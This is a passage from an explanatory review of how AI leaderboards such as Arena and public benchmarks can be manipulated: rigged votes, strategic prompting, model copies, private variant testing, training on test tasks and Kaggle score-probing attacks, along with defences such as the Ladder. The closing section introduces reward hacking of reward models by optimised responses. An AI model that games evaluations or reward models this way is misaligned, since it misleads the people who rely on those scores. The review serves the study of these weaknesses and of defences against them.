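A now wins, although 55 voters still prefer B to A and also prefer B to C. Those voters each give both A and B an extra point for beating C, so the gap between A and B doesn't change. The other 45 give an extra point only to A, which turns its deficit of 10 into a lead of 35. A second copy of C would add another 45 to that lead.

A Bradley-Terry fit produces the same ranking as the Borda count if every pair of models meets equally often. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* includes a short proof. At the best fit, each model's actual number of wins equals the number that the fitted strengths predict:

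$$\text{wins of } i = s \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Here s is the number of votes per pair. The right-hand side is larger for stronger models, so a model with more wins must have a higher strength. If each voter in the example votes on all three pairs, A wins 145 votes and B wins 110. The fit then puts A about 92 Elo points ahead of B and predicts that A beats B 63% of the time, even though A won only 45% of their direct comparisons.

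The reversal depends on disagreement between voters. If all the votes followed the same Bradley-Terry strengths, adding C would not change the expected order of A and B. The proof also requires equal numbers of comparisons, which real arenas don't have. In the dataset of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models that Fleisig and colleagues used, one model took part in about 14,000 comparisons and the next in about 10,000. The Borda count therefore only suggests what might go wrong on an arena, and Fleisig and colleagues ran simulations to find out whether it does.

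### Voting on pairs that don't include the favoured model

The obvious way to rig an arena is to wait for a favoured model to appear and vote for it. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated this with historical Arena votes, assuming the manipulator recognised the model 95% of the time. Raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes. Casting them required 206,000 prompts, because the model rarely appeared and the manipulator abstained when it didn't. Low-ranked models had fewer votes and were easier to move, and one rose four places with 381 votes.

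Min and colleagues found that rigging votes on every pair is more efficient than rigging only the pairs that include the promoted model, because a model's rank depends on its rivals' strengths as well as its own. Suppose every pair has met equally often, and B has 110 wins while A has 105. Changing six of B's wins over C into losses would leave B with 104 and put A ahead, without any extra votes for A. The fit also links models through shared opponents, so when B's strength falls, a win over B counts for less and the ratings of models outside the pair change too.

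In their main simulation, Min and colleagues added 20,000 rigged votes to the historical ones. Voting for the favoured model only when it appeared raised it by 4 places on average, while casting rigged votes on every pair raised it by about 10. With votes on every pair, the model still rose 5 or 6 places when it never appeared. Adding 100,000 votes from other users reduced the gain by only about one place.

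Fleisig and colleagues tested two versions of this attack, which they call strategic voting, with up to 10,000 extra votes. In the slower version, the manipulator recalculates the ranking for each possible vote and casts the one that most helps the favoured model. This raised models by up to 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose by more than ten. In the quicker version, the manipulator votes for the favoured model whenever it appears and for the worse response otherwise. This raised models by at most 15 places, but it moved 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the slower version. A rise of two or three places needed fewer than 2,000 votes.

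These results assume that the manipulator can identify the models, or at least the favoured one. In a separate test, Fleisig and colleagues could usually recognise open-weight models but were much less reliable with proprietary ones. The simulated gains may therefore be too high for an outsider promoting a proprietary model. The model's owner could recognise it much more easily.

### Honest votes on chosen prompts

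People can raise a favoured model's rank by sending only prompts that suit it, which is called strategic prompting. They don't have to identify any model or vote dishonestly. To simulate this, Fleisig and colleagues found the language in which each model ranked highest and added up to 10,000 votes in that language. The largest gain was 15 places, with one model rising from 33rd to 18th on Hungarian prompts and another from 38th to 23rd on Croatian ones. As few as 500 added prompts could change a model's rank.

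The real gains might be smaller, because the added votes were copies of existing ones and a language needed only 20 comparisons to qualify. Picking a model's best language from about 40 on so little evidence risks the winner's curse, because the model may have done well in that language by luck. Copying the votes then repeats the lucky results. In a regression by Fleisig and colleagues, the gains tended to be larger when the model's best language had fewer comparisons, which fits this explanation. A real manipulator would collect new votes, and any advantage that came from luck would disappear.

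In a second test, which grouped prompts by broad traits such as creativity, complexity and mathematics, strategic prompting still raised models by up to 14 places. Luck probably explains less of the gain here than in the first test. These prompts would also be harder for a site to notice than a sudden increase in Croatian ones.

### Copies of other models

In voting theory, strategic nomination means entering extra candidates to change the winner. For each model they wanted to promote, Fleisig and colleagues found the existing model whose copies would help it most, then added up to ten copies of that model. One model rose from 19th to 4th, but most gains were between one and seven places. When they also added strategic prompts, the largest gain increased to 45 places, though only nine models rose by more than ten.

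| Simulated attack | What the manipulator adds | Which models must they identify? | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting, slower version | Up to 10,000 votes | All | 20 places |
| Strategic voting, quicker version | Up to 10,000 votes | The favoured model | 15 places |
| Strategic prompting | Up to 10,000 votes | None | 15 places |
| Copies of a helpful model | Up to ten copies | None | 15 places |
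| Copies and prompting | Both | None | 45 places |

Models rated just below a cluster of others were the easiest to move up the ranking, because a small rise in rating took them past several models at once.

The simulation gave each copy the same results as the original, including any lucky wins. A real copy would receive its own votes, so the gain would depend on how much of the original's record reflected a consistent pattern of strengths and weaknesses rather than luck.

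Some evidence suggests that the choice of candidates affects rankings even without an attack. Fleisig and colleagues removed each model family in turn and found that the remaining models moved by up to four places relative to each other. Removing a family also removes many votes, which changes the ranking by itself. But for 38% of models, the presence of one particular rival gave a bigger boost than the researchers could produce by removing the same number of votes at random.

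In a dataset of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models, removing the most influential model changed the rank of 28 others, one of them by ten places (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026, *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*).

### Copies of a developer's own model

A developer that copies its own model gets extra chances at a lucky ranking, even if every voter is honest and all voters agree. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* calls this the lottery-ticket effect. If n developers each have one equally good model, each has a 1/n chance of coming first. If one of them enters k copies, its chance rises to

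$$\frac{k}{k+n-1}$$

With ten developers, five copies raise the chance from 10% to about 36%.

How far a model can climb by entering several copies depends on the noise in the ratings. If the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 Elo points, the higher-rated of two copies will on average be rated about 5.6 points above its true strength, and the highest-rated of five about 11.6 points above. Neighbouring models in the top 20 are 3 points apart on average, so these gains would move a model up roughly two and four places, respectively.

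A copy also competes with every other model, which can help or hurt the developer. The paper proves that this second effect becomes small as the number of models and votes grows. With enough models and votes, an extra copy is worth entering if the model has a real chance, but no certainty, of topping a leaderboard that matters to its developer. With unlimited votes, luck would not affect the ranking, so the benefit would vanish.

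To measure the effect, the researchers treated Arena's published ratings from 1 January 2026 as correct and simulated new votes from them. Some models gained seven or more places from a single copy. The largest gains were on the leaderboards for coding, expert prompts and multi-turn conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. The main text leaderboard had more votes per pair, so gains there were much smaller. Models at the very top and bottom gained almost nothing on any leaderboard, partly because fewer models had ratings close to theirs.

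Each copy in this simulation received fresh results, so the simulation avoids the weakness of the one with copied votes. Its assumptions also favour the existing system, since all the simulated voters followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. It considers only models that appear publicly on the leaderboard, whereas a developer who can test variants privately need not publish the unlucky ones.

### Is a fragile ranking easy to attack?

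Arena rankings can be fragile even without an attacker. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top of a ranking. On Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) was enough to change first place.

Testing every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated the influence of each vote separately. If $w_n$ is the weight of vote n, the effect of changing it on the fitted strengths is approximately

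$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial w_n} = -H^{-1} g_n$$

Here $g_n$ is the gradient of that vote's loss, and H measures how strongly all the votes together constrain the fitted strengths. An upset has a larger gradient than an expected win, so it influences the fit more. The method removes the votes that do most to keep one model above another, then refits the ranking to check that the order has changed. It can miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the order, but the refit ensures that any change it reports does happen.

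Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the method to reversed and added votes. They needed to remove five votes, rather than two, to change first place on Arena, which may be because they searched or treated ties differently.

| Dataset | Votes or games | Removed | Reversed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 57,477 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 46 | No change |
| Basketball results | 109,892 | 24 | 15 | 55–77 |

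The table gives the number of changes that altered first place, with changes limited to 5% of each dataset. On Arena, adding nine votes was enough to alter it, even when every added vote went to the model with the higher rating.

MT-Bench, a benchmark of fixed questions, was far more stable: changing its leader required removing 2.7% of its votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because it uses expert judges and carefully written prompts. But MT-Bench also compares far fewer models, which probably leaves wider gaps between them. The basketball results support this second explanation, because removing 0.02% of the games changed the top team even though no careless voting was involved. Huang and colleagues also found that rankings based on AI judges were about as fragile as those based on human votes.

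With 57,477 votes on 64 models, each model on Arena took part in about 1,800 comparisons on average, which gives its rating a standard error of roughly 8 Elo points. Removing two votes can change the gap between two models by only about 1 point. The top two must therefore have been statistically tied, and their order was almost no evidence of which was better.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test, which counted a swap in rank only if the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped afterwards. This took 13 times as many vote changes on average. For example, swapping 22nd and 23rd place on Arena required removing 19 votes instead of 2. That is still only 0.03% of the votes, so the stricter test reduces the fragility but doesn't eliminate it.

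These results don't show that an outsider could take first place with two votes. An outsider can't delete or reverse other people's votes, and the method picks the most influential votes from a complete record. Random changes are much less harmful, and 30 of them barely altered the overall order in the researchers' tests. An outsider can add votes but can't choose which two models to compare. With 64 models there are 2,016 possible pairs, so if the site chose pairs evenly, casting nine votes on one particular pair would take about 18,000 prompts. By then, other people's votes would probably have changed the gap.

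In a more realistic test, a simulated manipulator saw one pair of models at a time and could vote or pass. Across several datasets, Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed about 74 votes on average to move a model across a chosen boundary in the ranking, compared with 92 using Min and colleagues' method. The test still assumed that the manipulator knew which models were on the screen, and the model had to move only one place.

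Larger leaderboards are harder to move. When Fleisig and colleagues varied the size of their dataset from a quarter of the original to double, the number of manipulated votes needed for a given gain grew roughly in proportion. Arena's text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, about 50 times as many as their dataset. If the pattern continues that far, a rise that took 2,000 votes in their simulation would take about 100,000 there. Some of Arena's specialist leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are much closer in size to their dataset.

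### Can a site make rigged votes too expensive?

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates the cost of an attack as

$$\text{identification cost} + \text{accounts needed} \times \text{cost per account} + \text{actions} \times \text{cost per action}$$

With no defences, a manipulator can do everything from one account for about $440, almost all of it spent on identifying the model. If the site allows only 100 prompts per account, the attack that used 206,000 prompts needs 2,060 accounts. Requiring a verified phone number or an established social media profile for each account makes those accounts more expensive. The site could also refuse to count votes on repeated prompts. The researchers estimate that this would add about $2.20 per prompt, or around $450,000 for the same attack, because the manipulator would have to prepare a new way of identifying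 the model each time. Rejecting repeated prompts would do little against a company that can already recognise its own model's responses.

Sites can also look for suspicious voting patterns. Min and colleagues tested a detector that compares each user's votes with those of ordinary users. It caught simple forms of rigging, but when the manipulator made about 20% of their votes look normal, the detection rate fell to 20% and the attack kept more than 85% of its effect. They also tried discarding any vote for a model with less than a 30% predicted chance of winning. The attack still raised its target model six or seven places, compared with about ten without the filter, and the filter would also discard honest votes for surprising winners.

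These defences target false votes from a few people, so a large group of genuine users can still vote honestly on prompts that favour one model. To limit the effect of such votes, Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that 10,000 extra prompts in Croatian could not increase Croatian's influence on the ranking.

Equal weights make each vote in a small group very influential, a drawback that their simulations do not explore. If a language with 20 comparisons counts as much as English, a manipulator could change the result for that language with a handful of votes. A site would need to set a minimum group size or combine small groups. Fleisig and colleagues also describe a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which similar prompts and responses share their influence, but only as a theoretical proposal.

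### Changing how the ranking counts wins

Harmonic reweighting reduces the value of beating many weak models. In the harmonic version of the Borda count, a voter's first choice gets 1 point, the second gets 1/2, the third gets 1/3, and so on. In the earlier example, adding C still reverses the order, from B leading A by 77.5 to 72.5 to A leading B by 72.5 to 70. But a second copy of C would add only 3.75 points to A's lead, and each further copy would add less. Under the ordinary count, every copy adds 45 points to A's lead.

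Some evidence from real elections suggests that this helps. Fleisig and colleagues cite research on two Pacific island countries. In Kiribati, which uses the ordinary Borda count for some elections, politicians have successfully used both strategic voting and strategic nomination. The same tactics seem far less effective in Nauru, which uses the harmonic version.

An arena can't apply this rule directly because its voters don't rank every model. Fleisig and colleagues instead ranked the models by how many others they beat head to head, then gave each win by the model at rank r a weight of

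$$(1-\beta) + \frac{\beta}{r}$$

When β is 0, all wins count equally. When β is 0.75, a win by the top model has a weight of 1 and a win by the tenth about 0.33. The table shows how much a model could gain from copies of the most helpful rival, and how closely the new ranking matched the ordinary one before any attack. Kendall's tau measures this match and is 1 when two rankings are identical.

| β | Largest gain | Average gain | Match with ordinary ranking |
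|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 places | 2.63 places | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 places | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 places | 0.852 |

The researchers prefer a β of 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8. However, the average gain rises slightly, and about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models change order even when nobody is attacking. A β of 0.5 reduces both the largest and the average gain and changes the order of about half as many pairs, so it may be better for a site where routine manipulation matters more than extreme cases. A β of 1 is worse on average. The researchers did not test whether reweighting helps against strategic voting or prompting.

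*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* proposes a different rule for developers who copy their own models. Each developer must rank its own entries, and the site caps each model's rating at the lowest rating among the entries its developer ranked above it. Suppose two identical copies have a true rating of 1,500 but by chance are rated 1,510 and 1,490. If the developer ranked the luckier copy first, the developer's best rating is 1,510. If it ranked the other first, both copies end up with 1,490. The developer can't know in advance which copy will be lucky, so its best rating averages 1,500, the same as with a single entry.

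In simulations with the January 2026 ratings, this rule almost eliminated the average gain from copying, although a few models still gained about two places. It also made the overall ranking more accurate when developers ranked their models correctly, and usually did so when they made moderate mistakes. The site doesn't need to detect which models are copies.

The researchers acknowledge a gap in the rule. If developers can add models over time, they can enter a copy, see how it does, then place a new copy above it, and repeat this until one scores well by chance. The rule also isn't designed for copies that help by taking wins from a rival, because it controls the ratings of a developer's own entries and those copies change how other models compare.

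A simpler response to noise is to give models the same rank when the site can't confidently tell them apart. A copy that scored well by luck, or a few rigged votes, would then often leave the ranking unchanged. As of March 2026, Arena published confidence intervals but did not allow ties in its ranks.

### What Arena does

The team behind *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* told Arena's developers about the problem in August 2024 and worked with them. When the paper appeared in January 2025, the site already had bot protection, limits on how quickly users could act, and checks for malicious users. It also discarded votes if a response revealed the model's name. It was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. Arena said at the time that it did not know of any attempts to manipulate the ranking, although a careful manipulator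 would try to look like an ordinary user.

These measures make false votes harder to cast, but they don't address skewed prompts or unhelpful copies. Fleisig and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no protection against either on any leaderboard. For ethical reasons, they did not try their attacks on the live site, and the earlier vote-rigging studies also used simulations. The reported gains therefore measure how easily the ranking method can be moved before Arena's other protections take effect.

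## What does a developer gain by private testing or by training on the benchmark?

Arena lets developers enter unreleased models under codenames and collect votes on them. A developer can then release the variant that did best, and readers of the leaderboard don't see how the others scored.

### Testing 27 variants and releasing one

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using about 2 million comparisons of 243 models from 42 developers. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 comparisons from the live site between January and March 2025. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Arena's separate leaderboard for vision models had another 16 from Meta. They found none from academic labs, and suspect that Arena had told only some developers about private testing. Several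 of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, so they have an interest in the result.

Singh and colleagues simulated a developer that draws variants from a family with an average true rating of 1,200, tests them all and keeps the top scorer. Their paper gives two conflicting figures for the gain. In its summary of findings, testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but in its description of the simulation, testing 20 raises it by about 50. The highest of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 20 is 1.87. The larger gain therefore requires measured ratings with a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the smaller one about 27. The gaps they found on the live site, described below, fit the smaller figure better.

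The winner's curse explains only part of such a gain. Suppose the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and each measurement has an error of 10. The best of 20 would then score about 50 points above the family average. About 43 of those points would come from picking a variant that voters prefer, and 7 from luck. A developer limited to one submission has to guess which variant voters will like, so private testing would be an advantage even if every rating were exact. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, private testing was enough to put a weaker family of models above a stronger one whose developer submitted only once.

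On the live site, the researchers entered two identical copies of an 8-billion-parameter Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so luck easily explains the gap. The researchers also entered two different versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Their margins of error also overlap, so the test suggests a real difference between the versions but doesn't establish one.

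### Does Arena's reply answer the criticism?

In April 2025, Meta's entry on the Arena leaderboard, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a version customised to appeal to human voters, different from the model Meta had released for download. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, said it would add the downloadable version to the site and promised to update its policies.

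Arena defended private testing mainly by saying that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* adds that every developer may test several variants, and that the bias "vanishes rapidly" as users cast fresh votes. Before that response, a tested model joined the leaderboard once it had 2,000 votes, including votes cast before its release. Arena promised that if more than ten variants had been in testing at once, it would label the model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 more votes.

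The reply is right about luck. With 2,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 8 points. If a developer tested 27 identical variants with 2,000 votes each, the luckiest would score about 16 points too high on average, or about five places near the top of Arena. This excess would halve if that variant received another 2,000 votes, and would fall below 2 points if it received another 18,000 instead. But a developer that tested exactly ten variants would avoid the label and still gain about 12 points at first.

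Fresh votes don't remove the rest of the gain, because voters really do prefer the chosen variant. The Decoder quotes the operators as saying that if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". This is a fair argument to the extent that votes measure what users need, but it doesn't answer Willison's objection that a company can test dozens of models and report only the best, which hides how reliably it builds good ones. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score and to set a public limit on private variants, such as three per developer at a time. With three identical variants, the average gain from luck would fall from 16 points to about 7.

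Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy last updated on 30 April 2026, has since closed the gap that Llama 4 exposed, at least on paper, by restricting the leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public. Arena still openly offers private testing. It tells users that their feedback on codenamed models can influence which models "move forward", and LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests alongside 400 public models.

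### Learning from Arena's prompts

Private testing also gives developers data. A developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt users send that model, so testing more variants brings in more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Old prompts are useful because users repeat them. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

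To measure how much training on Arena data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. They tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o to judge their responses against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

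| Training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena. That may be too strong, because a model can become better at answering ordinary users without learning more facts. It can also learn a style that GPT-4o overrates, and a test with an AI judge can't distinguish this from better answers.

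### Training on a task as a bribe

Many benchmarks combine scores from separate tasks whose questions are public, and a developer can raise a model's score on a task by training on its questions and answers. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) cite research that links leaderboard rank to commercial adoption, which gives developers a reason to do this. They treat a benchmark as an election in which each task is a voter that ranks the models by score. Training on a task is equivalent to bribing one voter to move the developer's model to the top of its ranking and leave the other models in the same order. A benchmark is weaker if a developer can reach first place by bribing fewer tasks.

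If the benchmark averages the scores, the cheapest plan is easy to find. The developer works out how far the model's score could rise on each of the m tasks, sorts these gains from largest to smallest, and trains on the first k for which

$$G_1 + G_2 + \dots + G_k \;\ge\; m \times (\text{leader's average} - \text{model's average})$$

For example, suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, the leader averages 80% and the developer's model averages 70%. The model needs 100 more points in total to match the leader. If it scores 40% and 50% on its two worst tasks, perfect scores on those two would add 110 points and put it first.

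Finding the tasks that would put a model first with the least training is NP-hard under both the Borda count and mean win rate. Mean win rate averages the share of models that a model matches or beats on each task, and it produces the same ranking as the Borda count when no scores tie. The problem is hard because one set of tasks has to put the model ahead of every rival at once, and training on a task takes a win only from rivals that were ahead on it.

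This difficulty offers little protection in practice. Each rival can lose only one win per task, which hardly matters on a leaderboard with thousands of models. A developer could therefore get very close to the smallest possible set of tasks by picking those on which the model would overtake the most others. Gordienko and colleagues used standard optimisation software to find the exact minimum for MMLU with 22 models and for BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of reasoning tasks, with 4,507 models. The table shows how many tasks the median model would need to come first.

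| Rule for combining tasks | MMLU (57 subjects) | BBH (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Under pairwise majority, a model ranks above another if it does at least as well on at least half of the tasks. To come first, it has to do so against every rival.

An invented example shows why mean win rate is much harder to manipulate than the arithmetic mean of scores. Suppose a model beats 50% of the other models on each of 24 tasks, while the leader beats 95%. On a task that it trains on, the model beats every other model and finishes 5 points ahead of the leader. On every other task it is 45 points behind. It therefore needs nine trained tasks to make up for each untrained one, so it has to train on 22 of the 24 to overtake the leader. Now suppose the ranking uses the arithmetic mean,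 and the same model scores 45% on every task while the leader scores 70%. A perfect score puts the model 30 points ahead on each trained task, and it is only 25 points behind on the rest, so training on 11 tasks is enough.

The researchers assume that a model scores 100% on any task it has trained on. They acknowledge that this favours the developer, but it also exaggerates the difference between the rules. If training raised the score only to 80% in the example, the developer would need to train on 18 tasks instead of 11 under the mean. Under mean win rate, the developer would still need 22, as long as 80% was enough for first place on a task.

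The medians also describe models in the middle of the table, which are not the ones most likely to take first place by cheating. On BBH, ranking by the mean would let about 44 of the 4,507 models reach the top by training on five tasks or fewer, compared with about 22 under mean win rate and 15 under pairwise majority. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could do so under the mean and one under each of the other two rules. Mean win rate therefore still helps near the top, but it isn't clearly better there than pairwise majority.

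Mean win rate best resists training on tasks, but, like the Borda count, it can be manipulated by adding copies of models. HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks, originally ranked models by mean win rate. Its 2025 version switched to mean scores, partly because a model's win rate depended on which other models were present. Pairwise majority avoids this problem because other models can't affect the result between two models, but it can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Neither benchmark had such a cycle at the top.

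### What happens when every developer practises?

Gordienko and colleagues consider one developer whose rivals do nothing. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) let all the developers respond to each other. They study training on questions similar to the test's and in the same format. This is milder than training on the test itself, is hard to detect, and often doesn't break benchmark rules. In their model, the benchmark's designer announces how the test will work, and each developer then chooses how much of this training to do. A developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of the training.

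Suppose model A would score 80% without practice and model B 79%. First place is worth 100 units more than second, and each percentage point gained through practice costs 10. If neither developer practises, B's developer can take first place by spending slightly more than 10 units, and so gain 100. A's developer then has a reason to practise too, and they keep outspending each other until first place is no longer worth the cost. The loser is spending money for nothing, so it stops. The winner can then cut back, which makes overtaking cheap again.

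The competition never settles because it has no Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer could gain by changing only its own. Chen and colleagues prove that if ties go to the stronger model, the only possible equilibrium is one in which nobody practises and the ranking is correct. It exists only if, for every model below first place,

$$\text{cost of overtaking the next model} \;\ge\; \text{extra reward for the higher rank}$$

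Chen and colleagues state in their abstract that current benchmarks have no equilibrium, but they prove this only for benchmarks where at least one place in the ranking is worth more than it costs to win. That condition is plausible where scores are close together, but they did not measure what a place is worth to any company. They also considered only fixed choices of effort, so an equilibrium in which developers choose their effort at random remains possible.

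They propose tune-before-test, in which the designer trains every model on the same practice data before testing it. Practice has diminishing returns, so a developer gains little by giving more to a model that has already had plenty. They tested this on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, with five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. With no tuning, one model needed only 18 extra training steps of eight examples each to overtake the next. After every model had been tuned for 3,000 steps, the estimated number of extra steps needed rose to 384,668. The exact number is unreliable because it comes from extending curves fitted over 3,000 steps to more than 100 times that length, but the increase is clearly large.

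The curves also suggest that a little tuning goes a long way. In their simplest form, the log-odds of a correct answer rise in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. Let e₀ be the number of extra steps that the weaker model needs to catch up without tuning, and γ its rate of improvement divided by the stronger model's. If both models have the same minimum and maximum scores, then after Δ steps of tuning the weaker one needs e extra steps, where

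$$1+\Delta+e = (1+e_0)(1+\Delta)^{1/\gamma}$$

For the pair that was hardest to stabilise, Chen and colleagues estimate e₀ at about 13.7 and γ at 0.33. With these values, four steps of tuning would raise the number of steps the weaker model needs to catch up from 14 to about 1,900. If both models improved at the same rate, the number would rise only to about 69. Most of the protection in this example therefore comes from the stronger model learning faster, which may not happen with models from different companies.

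Tune-before-test requires the designer to pay for the tuning and to have a way to train every model, which is difficult if a company won't share its weights. Chen and colleagues also note that tuning blurs the difference between what a model can already do and how quickly it adapts. Tuning also wouldn't remove an advantage that came from memorising the test answers, because practice on other questions wouldn't teach those answers to the other models.

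### Learning hidden answers from the scores

Every score a benchmark returns reveals something about its answers, even if they are kept secret. On Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, entrants submit a list of predicted answers and receive a score based on part of the hidden test set. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how an entrant could climb such a leaderboard without looking at the questions.

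Suppose every answer is yes or no. The attacker submits k random lists of answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and builds a final list by taking the majority answer to each question. Each list that the attacker keeps is right slightly more often than chance, by about 0.4/√n on average, where n is the number of questions behind the score. The majority vote adds up these small advantages. When they are small, the final list scores about

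$$0.5 + 0.225\sqrt{k/n}$$

With 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, the combined list gets a public score of about 61%. Choosing the best of the random lists would give about 53%, so combining them inflates the score much more than the winner's curse alone. The combined list is right only half the time on questions that did not count towards the public score.

Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, but Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works even when scores are rounded to 1/√n, or about 1.6 percentage points in this example. Kaggle also limited how often entrants could submit and protected the final ranking by using separate questions for it. The public leaderboard can still mislead people during the competition.

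The Ladder is an algorithm that reveals a new score only when it is clearly better than the entrant's previous best. It uses error rates, so lower is better, and a fixed step size η:

1. Calculate the submission's error rate on the hidden questions.
2. If it is lower than the best published rate by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, return the old best rate again.

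With a step of 0.01 and a previous best error rate of 0.30, a submission with an error rate of 0.296 would receive a score of 0.30, and one with 0.287 would receive 0.29. In the attack above, most random lists would receive only the old score, so the attacker wouldn't know which to keep.

Blum and Hardt define leaderboard error as the largest gap, at any point in the competition, between the published rate and the true rate of the best submission so far. For k submissions and a suitable η, they prove that it is very likely to be at most a constant times

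$$\left(\frac{\ln (kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

The proof bounds the number of different sequences of published error rates that an entrant could see. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so the published rate can improve only about 1/η times, however many submissions there are. The bound on sequences also limits how many different submissions the entrant could make in response. With enough questions, the measured rates of all these submissions are probably close to their true rates. A smaller η makes the scores more precise but allows more sequences, and balancing these two effects gives the cube root.

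Under ordinary scoring, the attack can produce an error that grows with √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 would make this error ten times larger, but with 4,000 questions the Ladder's bound would grow by only about 11%. The bound is still weak in absolute terms. For 1,000 submissions and 4,000 questions, it is about 0.16 before multiplying by the constant, which is more than the attack gains under ordinary scoring. Halving the bound takes about eight times as many questions. In *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, Zheng (2015) reaches the same cubic relationship and concludes that something like the Ladder is "inevitable". Blum and Hardt prove that no method can do better than a constant times √(ln k / n), which leaves a gap between the best guarantee and this limit.

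In experiments, the Ladder did much better than the bound suggests. The version tested sets its own step size with a statistical test, publishing a new score only if the improvement is larger than one standard error. With 4,000 questions, its error under attack stayed within what luck alone would produce among random submissions, even after the researchers adapted the attack to the algorithm. They also used the Ladder to rerun a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams, and the ranking barely changed. That competition had shown little overfitting, so the rerun shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest entrants but doesn't test whether it would have caught a dishonest one. The statistical test is also a heuristic and lacks the fixed-step version's proven guarantee.

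*Climbing a Shaky Ladder* (Hardt, 2017) presents a new attack that works better against the original Ladder algorithm than against a randomised version, the Shaky Ladder. The Shaky Ladder's random noise makes it harder to infer anything from whether a submission improved the score. It lowers the error bound from roughly n^(−1/3) to n^(−2/5), where n is the number of test questions, so halving the bound takes about 5.7 times as many questions instead of eight.

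The reusable holdout, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues introduced in 2015, also relies on noise but answers a wider range of questions. It compares a model's results on the training data and the hidden data. If the two are close, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden data. Otherwise, it returns the hidden result with noise added. An analyst can therefore check every idea, including the bad ones, but guaranteeing accuracy for every answer is harder than for the best score alone. Blum and Hardt cite proofs that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient method can stay accurate for many more than n² questions when each can depend on earlier answers. The Ladder avoids this limit because it doesn't give accurate scores to submissions that fail to improve on the best.

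All of these methods assume that the organiser controls what each entrant learns. If the Ladder tracks each team separately, somebody with several accounts could collect a separate series of scores with each one. Blum and Hardt suggest tracking each place on the leaderboard instead, so that a new account would not get a fresh start.

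## Do ensembles and cautious scoring prevent exploitation?

The Ladder protects a benchmark by hiding small changes in score. Developers can't hide a reward model's scores because the optimiser uses them, so the usual defences are meant to make the scores harder to exploit. An ensemble combines several reward models or judges, since the others may correctly score a response that one overrates. Pessimistic scoring lowers the scores of responses that may be overrated. Both have reduced reward hacking in experiments, but an ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share, and overly pessimistic scoring rejects good responses.

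### When a response fools one scorer

Developers usually combine scores by taking the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers a response's combined score when its individual scores differ. The table applies each rule to five invented responses.

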